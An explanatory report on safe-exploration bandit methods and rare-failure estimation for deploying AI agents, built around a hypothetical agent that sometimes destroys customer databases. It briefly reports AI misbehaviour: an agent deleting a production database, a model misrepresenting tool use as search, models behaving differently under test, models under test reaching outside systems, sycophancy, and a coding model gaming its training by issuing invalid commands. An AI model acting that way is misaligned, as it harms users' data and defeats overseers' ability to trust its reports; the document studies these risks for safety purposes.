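Bankruptcy is the easiest irreparable loss to model because it ends the experiment. Perotto, Bourgais and colleagues (2019), in *Open Problem*, introduced the survival bandit, in which a player starts with a budget that every reward raises or lowers. If the budget runs out, the player is ruined and play stops for good. The player only has to stay solvent, not keep up with a baseline as a conservative bandit does.

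Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, worked out what a good strategy looks like, mostly for arms whose reward is −1, 0 or 1. If a player uses one such arm forever, the chance of ruin is

(chance of losing 1 / chance of gaining 1)^(starting budget),

or 100% if the arm loses at least as often as it gains. The table applies this to the three arms in one of their simulations, where the starting budget is 9.

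| Arm | Loses 1 | No change | Gains 1 | Average reward | Chance of ruin if played forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.10 | 13% |
| 2 | 5% | 85% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 60% | 0% | 40% | −0.20 | 100% |

Arm 1 has the best average, but arm 2 is far safer. A player who knew this would use arm 2 until the budget was large enough to make ruin unlikely, then switch to arm 1.

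If a player who doesn't know the arms divides the budget among them and drops any arm that has lost its share, ruin requires every arm to lose its share. The probability of ruin is therefore the product of the arms' separate probabilities of losing their shares. With a share of 3 for each arm in the table, that is 51% × 12.5% × 100%, or about 6.4%. In their main result, Riou and colleagues prove that any strategy with a lower chance of ruin than this one on some set of arms has a higher chance on another set. For example, playing only arm 2 would cut the risk to 0.2%, but would lead to certain ruin if arms 2 and 3 were swapped.

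So no strategy earns the most on every problem. The differences between strategies are large because a ruined player misses all later rewards. An extra 1% chance of ruin lowers expected earnings by about 1% of what the whole experiment would have earned, so regret in the usual sense can't be kept small. Riou and colleagues settle for a strategy such that any other strategy that beats it on some problems does worse on others.

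Their algorithm runs UCB among the arms that haven't lost their shares of the budget. Each time the budget passes a new threshold, the algorithm divides it into new, larger shares, so it can explore more freely as the budget grows. In 200 simulated runs of 20,000 rounds each with the arms above, it went bankrupt 4.5% of the time, compared with 10% for UCB and 30% for a form of Thompson sampling.

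Version A never loses money, a case that Riou and colleagues set aside as too easy. Suppose the company starts with a reserve of $20,000. If it uses B from the start, it has a 24% chance of being bankrupted by a catastrophe in the first 27,000 or so tasks. If it instead uses A until the reserve is just over $50,000, which takes about 30,000 tasks, it can then always pick the version with the higher average so far and never go bankrupt.

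Like a conservative budget, this rule protects only the company, because after the first 30,000 tasks B gets every task until it destroys a customer's data.

### Heaven or Hell

A player in the survival bandit can at least learn from small losses. That isn't possible in the problem that Plaut and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell", because the agent's first choice is irreversible. One of its two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which.

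No algorithm can guarantee a failure probability below 50%, however many rounds it plays. If it picks the left action with probability p, it fails with probability p when Hell is on the left and 1 − p when Hell is on the right, and at least one of these is 50% or more.

B poses a milder version of the problem, because the company can keep using A and give up at most ten cents a task.

Any useful guarantee therefore needs a further assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort the usual assumptions into three kinds: all errors are recoverable, the agent knows enough in advance to avoid catastrophe, or the agent can get outside help. Liaw and Plaut remove the need for help by assuming that the agent can always safely do nothing and that similar tasks have similar results.

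### Committing or abstaining

In Liaw and Plaut's model, an agent already has a policy that works well on familiar tasks. The agent sees each task as a list of n numbers, x, and can either commit, which means following the policy, or abstain. If it abstains, it earns nothing and learns nothing about what committing would have earned.

Committing earns r(x) on average, with sub-Gaussian noise. The average r(x) is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, because a single action can do unlimited damage but rarely unlimited good. The distance ‖x‖ from a central, fully familiar task measures how unfamiliar a task is. Liaw and Plaut assume that r is positive at the centre and, as in SafeOpt, changes by at most L per unit of distance.

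They first show that an agent has to be cautious. Suppose r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖, and suppose very unfamiliar tasks are common enough that the average distance is infinite. An algorithm that always commits on the first task then has an expected regret of at least

L × (average distance) − 1,

which is infinite. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before committing does not help, nor does committing only with some fixed probability. Ordinary bandit algorithms fail in this way because they begin by trying every arm.

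The infinite regret depends on losses that have no upper limit. A $50,000 loss is finite, so the theorem doesn't apply to B as described. It is more relevant to a company that can't say how much damage its agent could do.

Their other impossibility theorem shows that caution isn't always enough. Suppose every task lies at distance T from the centre, and a fair coin decides between two worlds. In the good world, committing always earns 1. In the bad one, it earns 1 − LT. Both are consistent with the assumptions, and the agent can't tell them apart until it commits. There are two cases:

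- If the agent ever commits, the world is bad half the time, so it loses (LT − 1)/2 on average on its first attempt.
- If it never commits, the world is good half the time, so it misses T/2 on average.

In both cases regret grows in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee slower growth. When every task is this unfamiliar, an algorithm can avoid the risk only by always abstaining.

### The trusted region

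Between these extremes, some tasks are familiar and others are not. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a ball of radius ln T around the central task. This is the trusted region. Abstain on tasks outside it.
2. Divide the region into small cubes, called bins, with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
3. When a task falls in a bin, take the average reward from past commitments in that bin. Add a confidence margin, and an allowance for how much r can vary within the bin.
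4. If the total is below zero, abstain in that bin from then on. Otherwise commit.

Steps 3 and 4 are as optimistic as UCB, since the agent commits unless the data show that committing is harmful. All the protection against catastrophe comes from step 1. Because r is positive at the centre and falls by at most L per unit of distance, a commitment inside the region loses at most about L ln T on average. For 100 million tasks, that is about 18L.

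The expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where σ is the noise width. The last term counts the tasks outside the region, where the agent may be giving up good opportunities. For any fixed distribution of tasks, the whole bound grows more slowly than T.

The bound quickly becomes useless as the number of features, n, rises. For T = 100 million, ignoring constants, its first term is about 73 million times (L + σ²) with one feature and about 6 billion times (L + σ²) with two, whereas an agent that never commits has a regret of at most 100 million. There are about 11 million bins with two features, or roughly nine tasks per bin, and about 1.7 billion with three, so most bins would never receive a task. Describing what an AI agent has been asked to do would surely take more than three numbers.

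Liaw and Plaut ran simulations with a single input feature, x, for up to 500,000 rounds, with ten runs in each setting. They compared their cautious algorithm with always committing, always abstaining, and a version of UCB for problems where similar inputs have similar rewards. Their algorithm and UCB both did well when committing always earned 1. When committing earned 1 − |x|, the agent had to learn to commit only when x was near zero. UCB learned this when inputs followed a normal distribution, because very unfamiliar inputs almost never came up. With a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme inputs far more often, UCB did very badly, while the cautious algorithm still learned where to commit.

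These are helpful illustrations, but the simulated danger increased steadily with distance, just as the algorithm assumes.

### Refusing tasks in the running example

For the company, abstaining means refusing a task, which earns nothing. B earns $0.60 a task on average. If the danger is spread evenly over all tasks, the policy with the lowest regret is therefore to accept every task, which would destroy the data of about 1,000 customers over 100 million tasks.

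Refusing is useful if the danger is concentrated in tasks that the agent can recognise. Suppose all of B's catastrophes happen when it runs into a credential problem, as Cursor did before deleting PocketOS's database. Suppose also that B has a credential problem on one task in 1,000 and destroys data on one in 100 of those tasks. B then loses an average of about $499 per task with a credential problem.

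If these tasks fall outside the trusted region, the agent refuses all 100,000 of them. The company gives up $110,000, and nobody loses any data. Sending them to A instead would cost $10,000, and every customer would be served.

If the tasks fall inside the region, the outcome depends on the noise width the agent uses. Suppose they share a bin. With an assumed width of $1, the agent stops after a single catastrophe. With the true width for these tasks, about $16,300, it would need to see about 160,000 of them before the margin was small enough for it to stop. The experiment has only 100,000, so the agent would accept every one and cause all 1,000 catastrophes. The company is well protected only if its distance measure already identifies credential problems as unfamiliar.

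### Irreparable only for a fixed experiment

Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is absolutely irreparable. A loss of size T in one round ruins an experiment of T rounds, because regret then grows in proportion to T, but any given loss hardly matters in a long enough experiment.

A $50,000 loss cancels everything A would earn in 50,000 tasks, but only 0.05% of what it would earn in 100 million. The algorithm's tolerance for risk also grows with the number of tasks, because the trusted region widens with ln T. A company that planned a longer experiment would therefore be willing to try less familiar tasks, even though a destroyed archive would be no easier to replace.

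The region also never grows during an experiment. Liaw and Plaut suggest that good results in one bin might justify extending the region nearby, but they leave this for later work. An agent that refuses a task learns nothing from it, unless someone can say what the right action would have been.

### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent ask a mentor, such as a doctor supervising a medical AI system. They also replace the sum of rewards with a product. Let μ_t be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through the whole experiment is then

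μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T.

Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, and Plaut and colleagues want it to approach zero as T grows. This is much stricter than requiring a low average regret. If B handled every task, its average μ would be 0.99999, but its product would be close to zero after a million tasks.

The agent never observes μ_t, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues assume that an answer carries over to similar tasks, so that using the mentor's action from a task at distance d changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d.

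Even with this assumption, they prove that an agent generally has to keep asking the mentor for help. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, there are problems on which the agent will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor certainly would not.

For example, suppose each task is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into a million equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help predict which is safe in the next. With L = 1, the risky action can have a risk of up to 1 in 2 million in the middle of a section, or 1 in 4 million on average.

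An agent that asks 10,000 questions learns the right action in at most 1% of the sections. It has to guess in the others, so over 100 million tasks it is wrong about 50 million times. Each mistake is almost harmless, but the chance of surviving them all is about 4 in a million. In the general proof, the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T.

### When the agent can ask less often

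The example works because the mentor's answers follow no pattern. Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can ask less and less often if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

One version of this condition is that the class has a finite VC dimension and that no small set of tasks can be too likely. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of tasks for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. If an adversary can choose the tasks freely, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension instead, which is a stricter requirement.

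For two possible actions, the algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Give equal weight to each policy in a finite set that approximates the class.
2. On a small random share of tasks, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. On other tasks, pick a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it recommends.
4. If the mentor has chosen that action on a recorded task nearby, take it. Otherwise ask the mentor and record the answer.

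The random questions limit how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the distance check limits the danger of each disagreement. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with one feature, 100 million tasks and L = 1, the agent makes about 460 mistakes. Each adds at most about 5 in a million to the chance of catastrophe, for a total of about 0.2%.

The bound on regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) × ln T, so it shrinks very slowly if n is large. With ten features and 100 million tasks, it is well above 1, so it places no limit on a probability. It is also hard to see how a company could specify a simple class certain to contain a human reviewer's judgments about any command an agent might issue.

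### Actions with no way back

In that model, the agent's choices affect its safety but not how it compares with the mentor in later rounds, because both face the same tasks. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues covers environments where an action can lead somewhere the agent can never leave. The agent and the mentor start from the same place, then follow separate paths. If the mentor ends up somewhere good and the agent gets stuck somewhere bad, the agent's regret includes all the reward it misses afterwards.

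The proof builds the algorithm in stages, starting with a method that learns well when it sees the right answer every time. It converts this into a method that asks on only a random share of tasks, then adds the distance check, which makes the agent ask whenever a situation is unfamiliar. The last stage leaves the algorithm unchanged. Plaut and colleagues show that if its catastrophe regret is at most R on every problem of the kind they consider, its loss of ordinary reward is at most (T + 1) × R. Roughly speaking, this is because a departure from the mentor's path can reduce reward by at most 1 in each remaining round. If R shrinks to zero as T grows, the loss therefore grows more slowly than T.

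They believe this is the first such guarantee for environments with irreversible actions and infinitely many possible situations. Earlier work also used mentors. Cohen and Hutter studied agents that are pessimistic about what they don't know, an idea close to the cautious guardrail of Bengio and colleagues. Kosoy proved reward guarantees for finite environments and showed that an agent can eventually do better than a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

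The newer result relies on the algorithm asking a great many questions. The table shows what the two papers' bounds imply for 100 million tasks, leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how widely the tasks vary.

| Number of features | Share of tasks referred to the mentor, 2024 bound | Share referred, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 10% |
| 10 | 64% | 43% |
| 100 | 96% | 91% |

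Plaut and colleagues say that the number of questions grows only barely slower than T when there are many features, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that past examples could greatly reduce the number. An established company would have such examples, at least for the situations that A has encountered.

The algorithm also has to measure distances perfectly, which amounts to always recognising an unfamiliar situation, and that is still an unsolved problem. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two X-rays showing spots of 3 and 3.1 mm, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. In computer commands, a difference of a few characters can be decisive, since it may be all that separates the path to a temporary folder from the path to a live database.

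### A human reviewer for Version B

Suppose B handles 100 million tasks and refers 1% of them to a human reviewer, who sees the planned command before B runs it. At two minutes each, a million reviews take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 people working full time for a year. At $60 an hour, each review costs $2, which is more than B earns on the task. But the reviews add an average of two cents per task across all 100 million, a fifth of the extra ten cents that B earns compared with A on an ordinary task.

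The number of customers this protects depends on which tasks B refers to the reviewer. Without review, B would destroy data on about 1,000 tasks. The table shows the expected number of tasks on which B would still destroy data with review, under different assumptions about B and the reviewer.

| Share of the dangerous tasks that B refers | Share of those that the reviewer misses | Expected catastrophes |
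|---|---|---|
| 1% (a random sample) | 0% | 990 |
| 90% | 0% | 100 |
| 90% | 5% | 145 |
| 100% | 5% | 50 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

Random checks are useful for learning but prevent almost no harm. Nearly all the benefit comes from B detecting danger, and a version that detected danger reliably might not need a reviewer to stop it.

If 90% of dangerous tasks are referred and reviewers miss 5% of those, the company still earns $750,000 more with B than with A. B brings in an extra $10 million, while the reviews cost $2 million and the catastrophes cost $7.25 million. On purely financial grounds, that is a reason to use B. But the catastrophes destroy 145 databases, which is a poor result if the losses are irreparable.

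To have at most a 5% chance of any catastrophe, B and the reviewer together could miss only about one dangerous task in 20,000. If B referred every dangerous task and each reviewer missed 5% of them independently, it would take four reviewers per task and cost $8 million. Real reviewers are unlikely to be independent, because a command that looks harmless to one will often look harmless to the others. A reviewer would also approve about 999 safe commands for each dangerous one, which would make it difficult to stay attentive.

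The theoretical guarantee doesn't correct a reviewer's errors, because it measures the agent against the mentor, who is here the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer's judgment, applied to every task, would cause a catastrophe once in 10 million tasks. The reviewer would have about a 90% chance of completing a million tasks without a catastrophe, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 100 million. An agent that was almost certain to cause a catastrophe over those 100 million tasks would therefore have almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues accept this, and say that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

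Their model also gives the mentor a fixed policy, so the same task always gets the same answer. It doesn't allow for a tired reviewer who approves a command they would have rejected that morning. One such mistake can lead to others, because the agent records the approval and treats similar commands as familiar.

For this company, human review may not be the best choice. Refusing the million referred tasks would forgo $1.1 million, which is less than the $2 million cost of reviewing them. Giving them to A would forgo only $100,000, and A doesn't destroy data. B would still have to identify the dangerous tasks, but nobody would have to judge them correctly under time pressure. Human review makes more sense if no safe fallback can do the job, or if the agent can learn enough from the reviewer's answers to stop asking soon.

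## Learning about catastrophes before users are exposed

A company can also test Version B where a catastrophe does no damage, such as on a disposable copy of a database, in a simulation, or with a person who reads each command and lets none of them run. It then deploys only a version that passes. Catastrophes in these tests are harmless and informative, so the algorithm has no reason to avoid them, but they are hard to find. On ordinary tasks, the company needs about 300,000 tests of B for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, so it has to concentrate on tasks where a catastrophe is likely.

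*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) proposed an early model of this kind of training. A judge, such as a quality analyst, can label any record of an agent's behaviour as catastrophic or not, including behaviour in invented situations. An adversary, which may be an AI system, invents situations meant to make the agent fail, and the agent trains on its failures until the adversary can no longer produce one. Christiano doubts this can work on its own, because searching every possible situation is infeasible and a limited adversary may miss some.

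### A bandit with a test phase

*Online Learning 2*, an Alignment Forum post describing an idea of Jessica Taylor's, turns this into a bandit problem with two phases. In the exploration phase, the algorithm tries arms and sees their rewards and risks, and catastrophes cost nothing. It then picks one arm for deployment, and only that arm's average payoff counts. On a task x, an arm's payoff is

R(x) − C(x)/τ,

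where R(x) is its reward, which is at most b, and C(x) is its chance of causing a catastrophe. Here τ is the risk tolerance, so a τ of 1 in 10,000 prices a catastrophe at 10,000 units of reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen arm's average payoff should be within ε of the best.

The model uses three distributions over tasks:

- p(x) is how often task x comes up in ordinary use, which the company knows.
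- d(x) is the share of an arm's catastrophes that happen on task x, which the company doesn't know.
- g(x) is the company's guess at d(x).

The central assumption is that g(x) is at least d(x)/a for every task and every arm, where a is a known constant. If a = 10, a task that accounts for 20% of an arm's catastrophes must make up at least 2% of the draws from the guess. The guess can put most of its weight on harmless tasks as long as it includes every dangerous one. The model also assumes that at least one arm is perfectly safe.

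In each exploration step, the algorithm draws a task x from p to measure the reward and a task x′ from g to measure the risk. The arm's score is

R(x) − min( a(b + ε), p(x′)C(x′) / (g(x′)τ) ).

The ratio p/g is an importance weight. If a task is 100 times as common in the tests as in real use, each failure on it gets a weight of 1/100.

The cap of a(b + ε) doesn't distort the choice of arm. By the central assumption, the weighted penalty on any test is at most a times the arm's average penalty, so if that average is b + ε or less, the weighted penalty never exceeds the cap. A more dangerous arm's penalty may exceed the cap, but its capped penalty averages at least b + ε. Its average score is therefore −ε or lower, while the safe arm scores at least zero, so the algorithm can reject the dangerous arm without learning exactly how dangerous it is.

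### How much the guess saves

Leaving out constants, the number of exploration steps for K arms is

- K(b + 1/τ)² × ln(1/δ)/ε² if the tests use only ordinary tasks, and
- K(b + a(b + ε))² × ln(1/δ)/ε² if they also use the guess.

With two arms, b = 1, τ = 1/10,000, a = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the first bracket is 10,001 and the second is 12, so the formulas give about 60 billion and about 86,000 steps respectively. The same bandit algorithm achieves both figures, and the saving comes from the guess. The guess lets the largest penalty on a single test fall from 10,000 to 11, and the number of steps grows with the square of the range.

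A commenter on the post suspected that the squared dependence on a was an artefact, and that testing an arm on tasks drawn from the guess would take a number of tests proportional to a. If a dangerous task always causes a catastrophe, an arm with any risk causes one on at least a tenth of the draws from the guess, so 29 harmless tests are enough for 95% confidence that the arm is safe. The reply agreed that the squared dependence was almost certainly unnecessary.

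The formula for ordinary tasks also overestimates how many tests are needed. About 300,000 harmless ordinary tasks would be enough to show that an arm's average penalty is below 0.1. That is still about 10,000 times more than 29, because the smaller number depends on a instead of 1/τ. Taylor's method also weighs risk against reward, whereas the simpler check only identifies arms with no risk.

For B, suppose again that catastrophes happen only on credential problems, that one task in 1,000 has one, and that B destroys data on one in 100 of those. If the company makes a tenth of its tests credential problems as varied as the real ones, B fails about once in 1,000 tests, so about 3,000 tests give a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Weighting each failure by 1/100 corrects the estimate to the true rate of 1 in 100,000. A harmless version also needs fewer tests to show that its catastrophe rate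 is below the break-even rate of 1 in 500,000. It needs 15,000 tests without a catastrophe instead of 1.5 million.

If the company tests interrupted connections instead and never includes a credential problem, no value of a satisfies the assumption, and B's estimated risk is zero however many tests it runs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates the error rates of language models that rarely fail, mixes ordinary cases into the failure-prone ones to keep the weights bounded. This is a sensible precaution, but it reveals unforeseen dangers slowly. If half the tests are ordinary tasks, such a danger appears at half its usual rate, and B needs about 600,000 tests for a 95% chance of at least one failure.

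*Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, the follow-up post, no longer keeps the phases separate and lets an adversary choose the tasks. In each round the algorithm either explores to learn the risk, forgoing any reward, or deploys for a reward and learns nothing. It explores more often when its estimate of the risk is higher. Regret and the number of exploration rounds both grow as T^(5/6), whatever the risk tolerance. For 100 million tasks that is about 4.6 million explorations, ignoring constants. At $2 per human review, these would cost about $9.3 million, nearly all of the $10 million that B's extra ten cents could earn. The algorithm also needs risk estimates that are never too low and whose total overestimation is small.

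### Measuring rare failures of language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used importance sampling to estimate how often very small language models would produce a particular token (a word or part of one) from random text. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they checked with about 4.3 billion random samples for each model and type of text. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that favoured the token and then reweighted the results, worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both worked better than ordinary sampling.

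An input search has to find at least one input that triggers the failure. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that for the rarest tokens, the search often finds none and returns an estimate of zero. They instead break the rare event into a chain of more likely steps and multiply the probabilities. Their method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, but a method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized much more. A company deciding whether to release B should prefer overestimates, because an underestimate could lead to the loss of a customer's data, while an overestimate costs ten cents a task.

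A model can also fail on a familiar input, because it chooses its words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested several models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most likely answer, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 random answers. To measure such rates, they altered each model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled from the altered model and reweighted the answers. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and about 500 were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

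Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, reached failure rates as low as B's. Their method needs a model from before and after the safety training that made a failure rare:

1. Reverse the change that the training made to each token's probability, and keep going past the original model until failures are common.
2. Use unlabelled samples to find a level of exaggeration at which the failure rate still seems to change steadily.
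3. Sample there, label the failures, and use their token probabilities to work out how fast the failure rate changes.
4. Extrapolate back to the trained model.

In one example, the model had to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. At the chosen level, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. About 1,000 labelled runs were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of runs to measure directly.

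These failures occurred in short pieces of code, while an agent may issue hundreds of commands before it deletes anything. Over sequences that long, a few samples can get enormous weights, for the same reason that two versions overlap less on long tasks. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) warn that an estimate can collapse if the altered model rarely produces some of the ways the failure can happen. They trained altered copies of two small models and used them to estimate the probability of events as rare as 1 in a billion. In their easiest setting, this was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. With 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error was still a factor of about 16. For B, an error that large could hide the difference between a version worth using and one that loses money.

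### Forecasting from the riskiest inputs

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. They measure each input's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This chance can be measurable even for an input that hasn't yet caused a failure. They convert each probability P into a score, −ln(−ln P). Among the riskiest inputs, the logarithm of the share of inputs above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extrapolate to a larger number of inputs.

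Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated requests for each. In most tests, the behaviour they forecast was producing one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all settings, the method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a bell curve fitted to all the scores. They forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond their test sets and assumed that the mix of requests stayed the same.

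B's risk would be hard to forecast because it jumps from zero on most tasks to 1% on credential problems. A test set of 1,000 ordinary tasks has a 37% chance of containing no credential problem, in which case the ten highest scores would give no information about the danger. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that the forecasts are usually too high, but can be too low when the test set misses a rare group of inputs with a high failure rate.

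### Rehearsing deployment

A company can replay real inputs instead of guessing which ones matter. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next reply. When the rate of a type of disallowed content later changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before.

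The predicted rates were less reliable. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator and falsely present this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments.

Agents make this problem worse, because letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues gave another model a copy of the code and records of earlier tool calls, and had it imitate the responses of an agent's tools. A judge model labeled the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. But a realistic session can still lack a decisive detail, such as the stray access key in the PocketOS case.

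The digital bank Nubank already screens customer-service agents this way, as Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) describe in *Screen Before You Serve*. Simulated customers talk to each candidate, and simulated tools answer its requests. The bank tried 29 configurations in over 16,000 conversations and put the winner into a live experiment, where the share of sessions resolved without a request for human help rose by 8.82 percentage points. This is a very good way to choose arms for ordinary quality. But with around 550 conversations per configuration, a failure as rare as B's would appear in only about one in 180 screenings. Because the tools are simulated, the screening also doesn't test what a command does to the bank's real systems.

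Agents may also behave differently because they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, although the usual worry is that agents behave better when tested. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. A company could therefore reject a good version based on such tests, as well as approve a bad one.

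### What the tests leave out

Replaying real conversations can reveal dangers nobody thought of, but only if they are common enough to appear. Williams and colleagues note that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million. Deliberate searches can find rarer failures, but the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that there may be far too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. The centre hopes to estimate the risk without finding a dangerous input, as Wu and Hilton tried to do with their less accurate method.

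Testing can itself be dangerous. Taylor's model lets the algorithm cause catastrophes freely during testing, which is acceptable only if they stay inside the simulation. UTV.ie's *AI Is Outgrowing the Software Testing Model That Built It* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that models under test had reached real outside systems.

A test result can also go out of date. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewordings of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If credential problems became ten times as common after B's release, B would destroy data once in 10,000 tasks. The company could predict this without new tests by applying the 1% failure rate to the new share of credential problems. If the company gave B a new tool, the old failure rates might no longer apply, and it would have to test B again.

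## What an AI product would have to supply

AI companies already use bandits to choose among models, prompts and product versions. The limits they publish are nearly always on spending. There seems to be no published case of a bandit in a live AI product under a limit on severe harm to users, although some companies may use such limits without publishing them.

### What current products limit

TensorZero's *Bandits in your LLM Gateway* describes open-source software that sits between an application and the language models it calls. Each arm is a combination of model, prompt and settings, and the company using the software picks one metric to maximise, such as user ratings. The algorithm divides requests in the proportions that should identify the best arm soonest. Once the chance of a wrong choice falls below a set level, 5% by default, it sends all further requests to the winner. In simulations,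 it found a winner in 37% less time than splitting requests equally. In an example with four arms that extracted names from text, it found a winner after roughly 1,000 requests. Even if Version B had received all of those requests, it would have had only about a 1% chance of destroying any data.

A router chooses a model for each request. Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *OrcaRouter*, describe a commercial one that maximises

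quality − 0.4 × cost − 0.3 × delay − penalties,

where quality, cost and delay each lie between 0 and 1. The penalties are for badly formatted output and for hitting a provider's rate limit. The formula has no term for harm.

Other routers limit spending. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) caps the average cost per request and excludes expensive models after overspending to prevent "catastrophic overspend on any single request". The most expensive model in the test cost about 1.5 cents a request. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili, 2026) limits the total cost of every run of consecutive queries. In a benchmark test with runs of five, its router never exceeded the limit in 5,000 queries, while a router without the limit exceeded it about 68 times. The two routers' answers were almost equally good.

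*Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a risk-averse bandit. Service stops when the budget runs out, so one very long answer can leave every later task unserved. The router therefore estimates the likely length of each model's longest answers instead of relying on the average. In its test phase it solved 682 programming problems for $0.81, while a commercial router solved 623 for $22.86. The method handles tail risk carefully, but the worst outcome in this setting is a large bill and an interrupted service.

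Some related work limits harm or error. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents run experiments on recommendation software. The system blocks a change that makes its metrics much worse and refers moderate warnings to a person, but those metrics are totals over many users, so one destroyed database would hardly change them. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses CVaR to train a language model whose caution a company can adjust afterwards, but leaves open how to choose the tail fraction. Dragazis and Pacchiano limit the harm in each round. They used a language model in their battery test, but only to turn the battery's recent history into input features.

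A company might claim that a risk-averse or conservative bandit algorithm would protect its users from catastrophic outcomes. That claim rests on several premises, which vary by algorithm.

### Whether the algorithm learns of the harm

A method that learns about harm from live results needs each harm to be recorded against the arm that caused it before the algorithm next divides the traffic. UCB, CVaR bandits, conservative bandits and methods that limit harm all depend on this. The main exception is an agent that asks a mentor for help, because it learns only from the mentor's answers.

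This is reasonable to ask of an agent that works through commands, because the company can log every command with the version that issued it, and customers soon notice when a live database is missing. The record doesn't have to be complete. If the company maximises the average, it has to record at least one in five of B's catastrophes. With fewer, B's recorded average stays above A's $1.00 however long the experiment runs. With CVaR at 5%, recording one in 100 is enough. This is an advantage of a risk-averse objective that the regret bounds don't show.

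Delayed feedback is harder to deal with. TensorZero notes that users may give feedback minutes, hours or days after a request. ParetoBandit stores each request's features so it can use a rating that arrives hours later, but this doesn't undo the decisions made in the meantime. If B handles 100,000 tasks a day and a customer takes 30 days to discover that an archive is gone, about 30 more customers will lose data before the first loss enters the record.

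The company may also be measuring the wrong thing. OpenAI gave this as one reason it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too readily. Users appeared to like the model in A/B tests, which compare versions on randomly chosen users, and no test before deployment tracked sycophancy. A more cautious algorithm would have received the same favourable results.

Missing data can also change how a model behaves. The coding company Cursor trains its Composer model on live use, and at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures didn't count against it. If B's catastrophes crash the session and the company discards crashed sessions, B's record will show no catastrophes.

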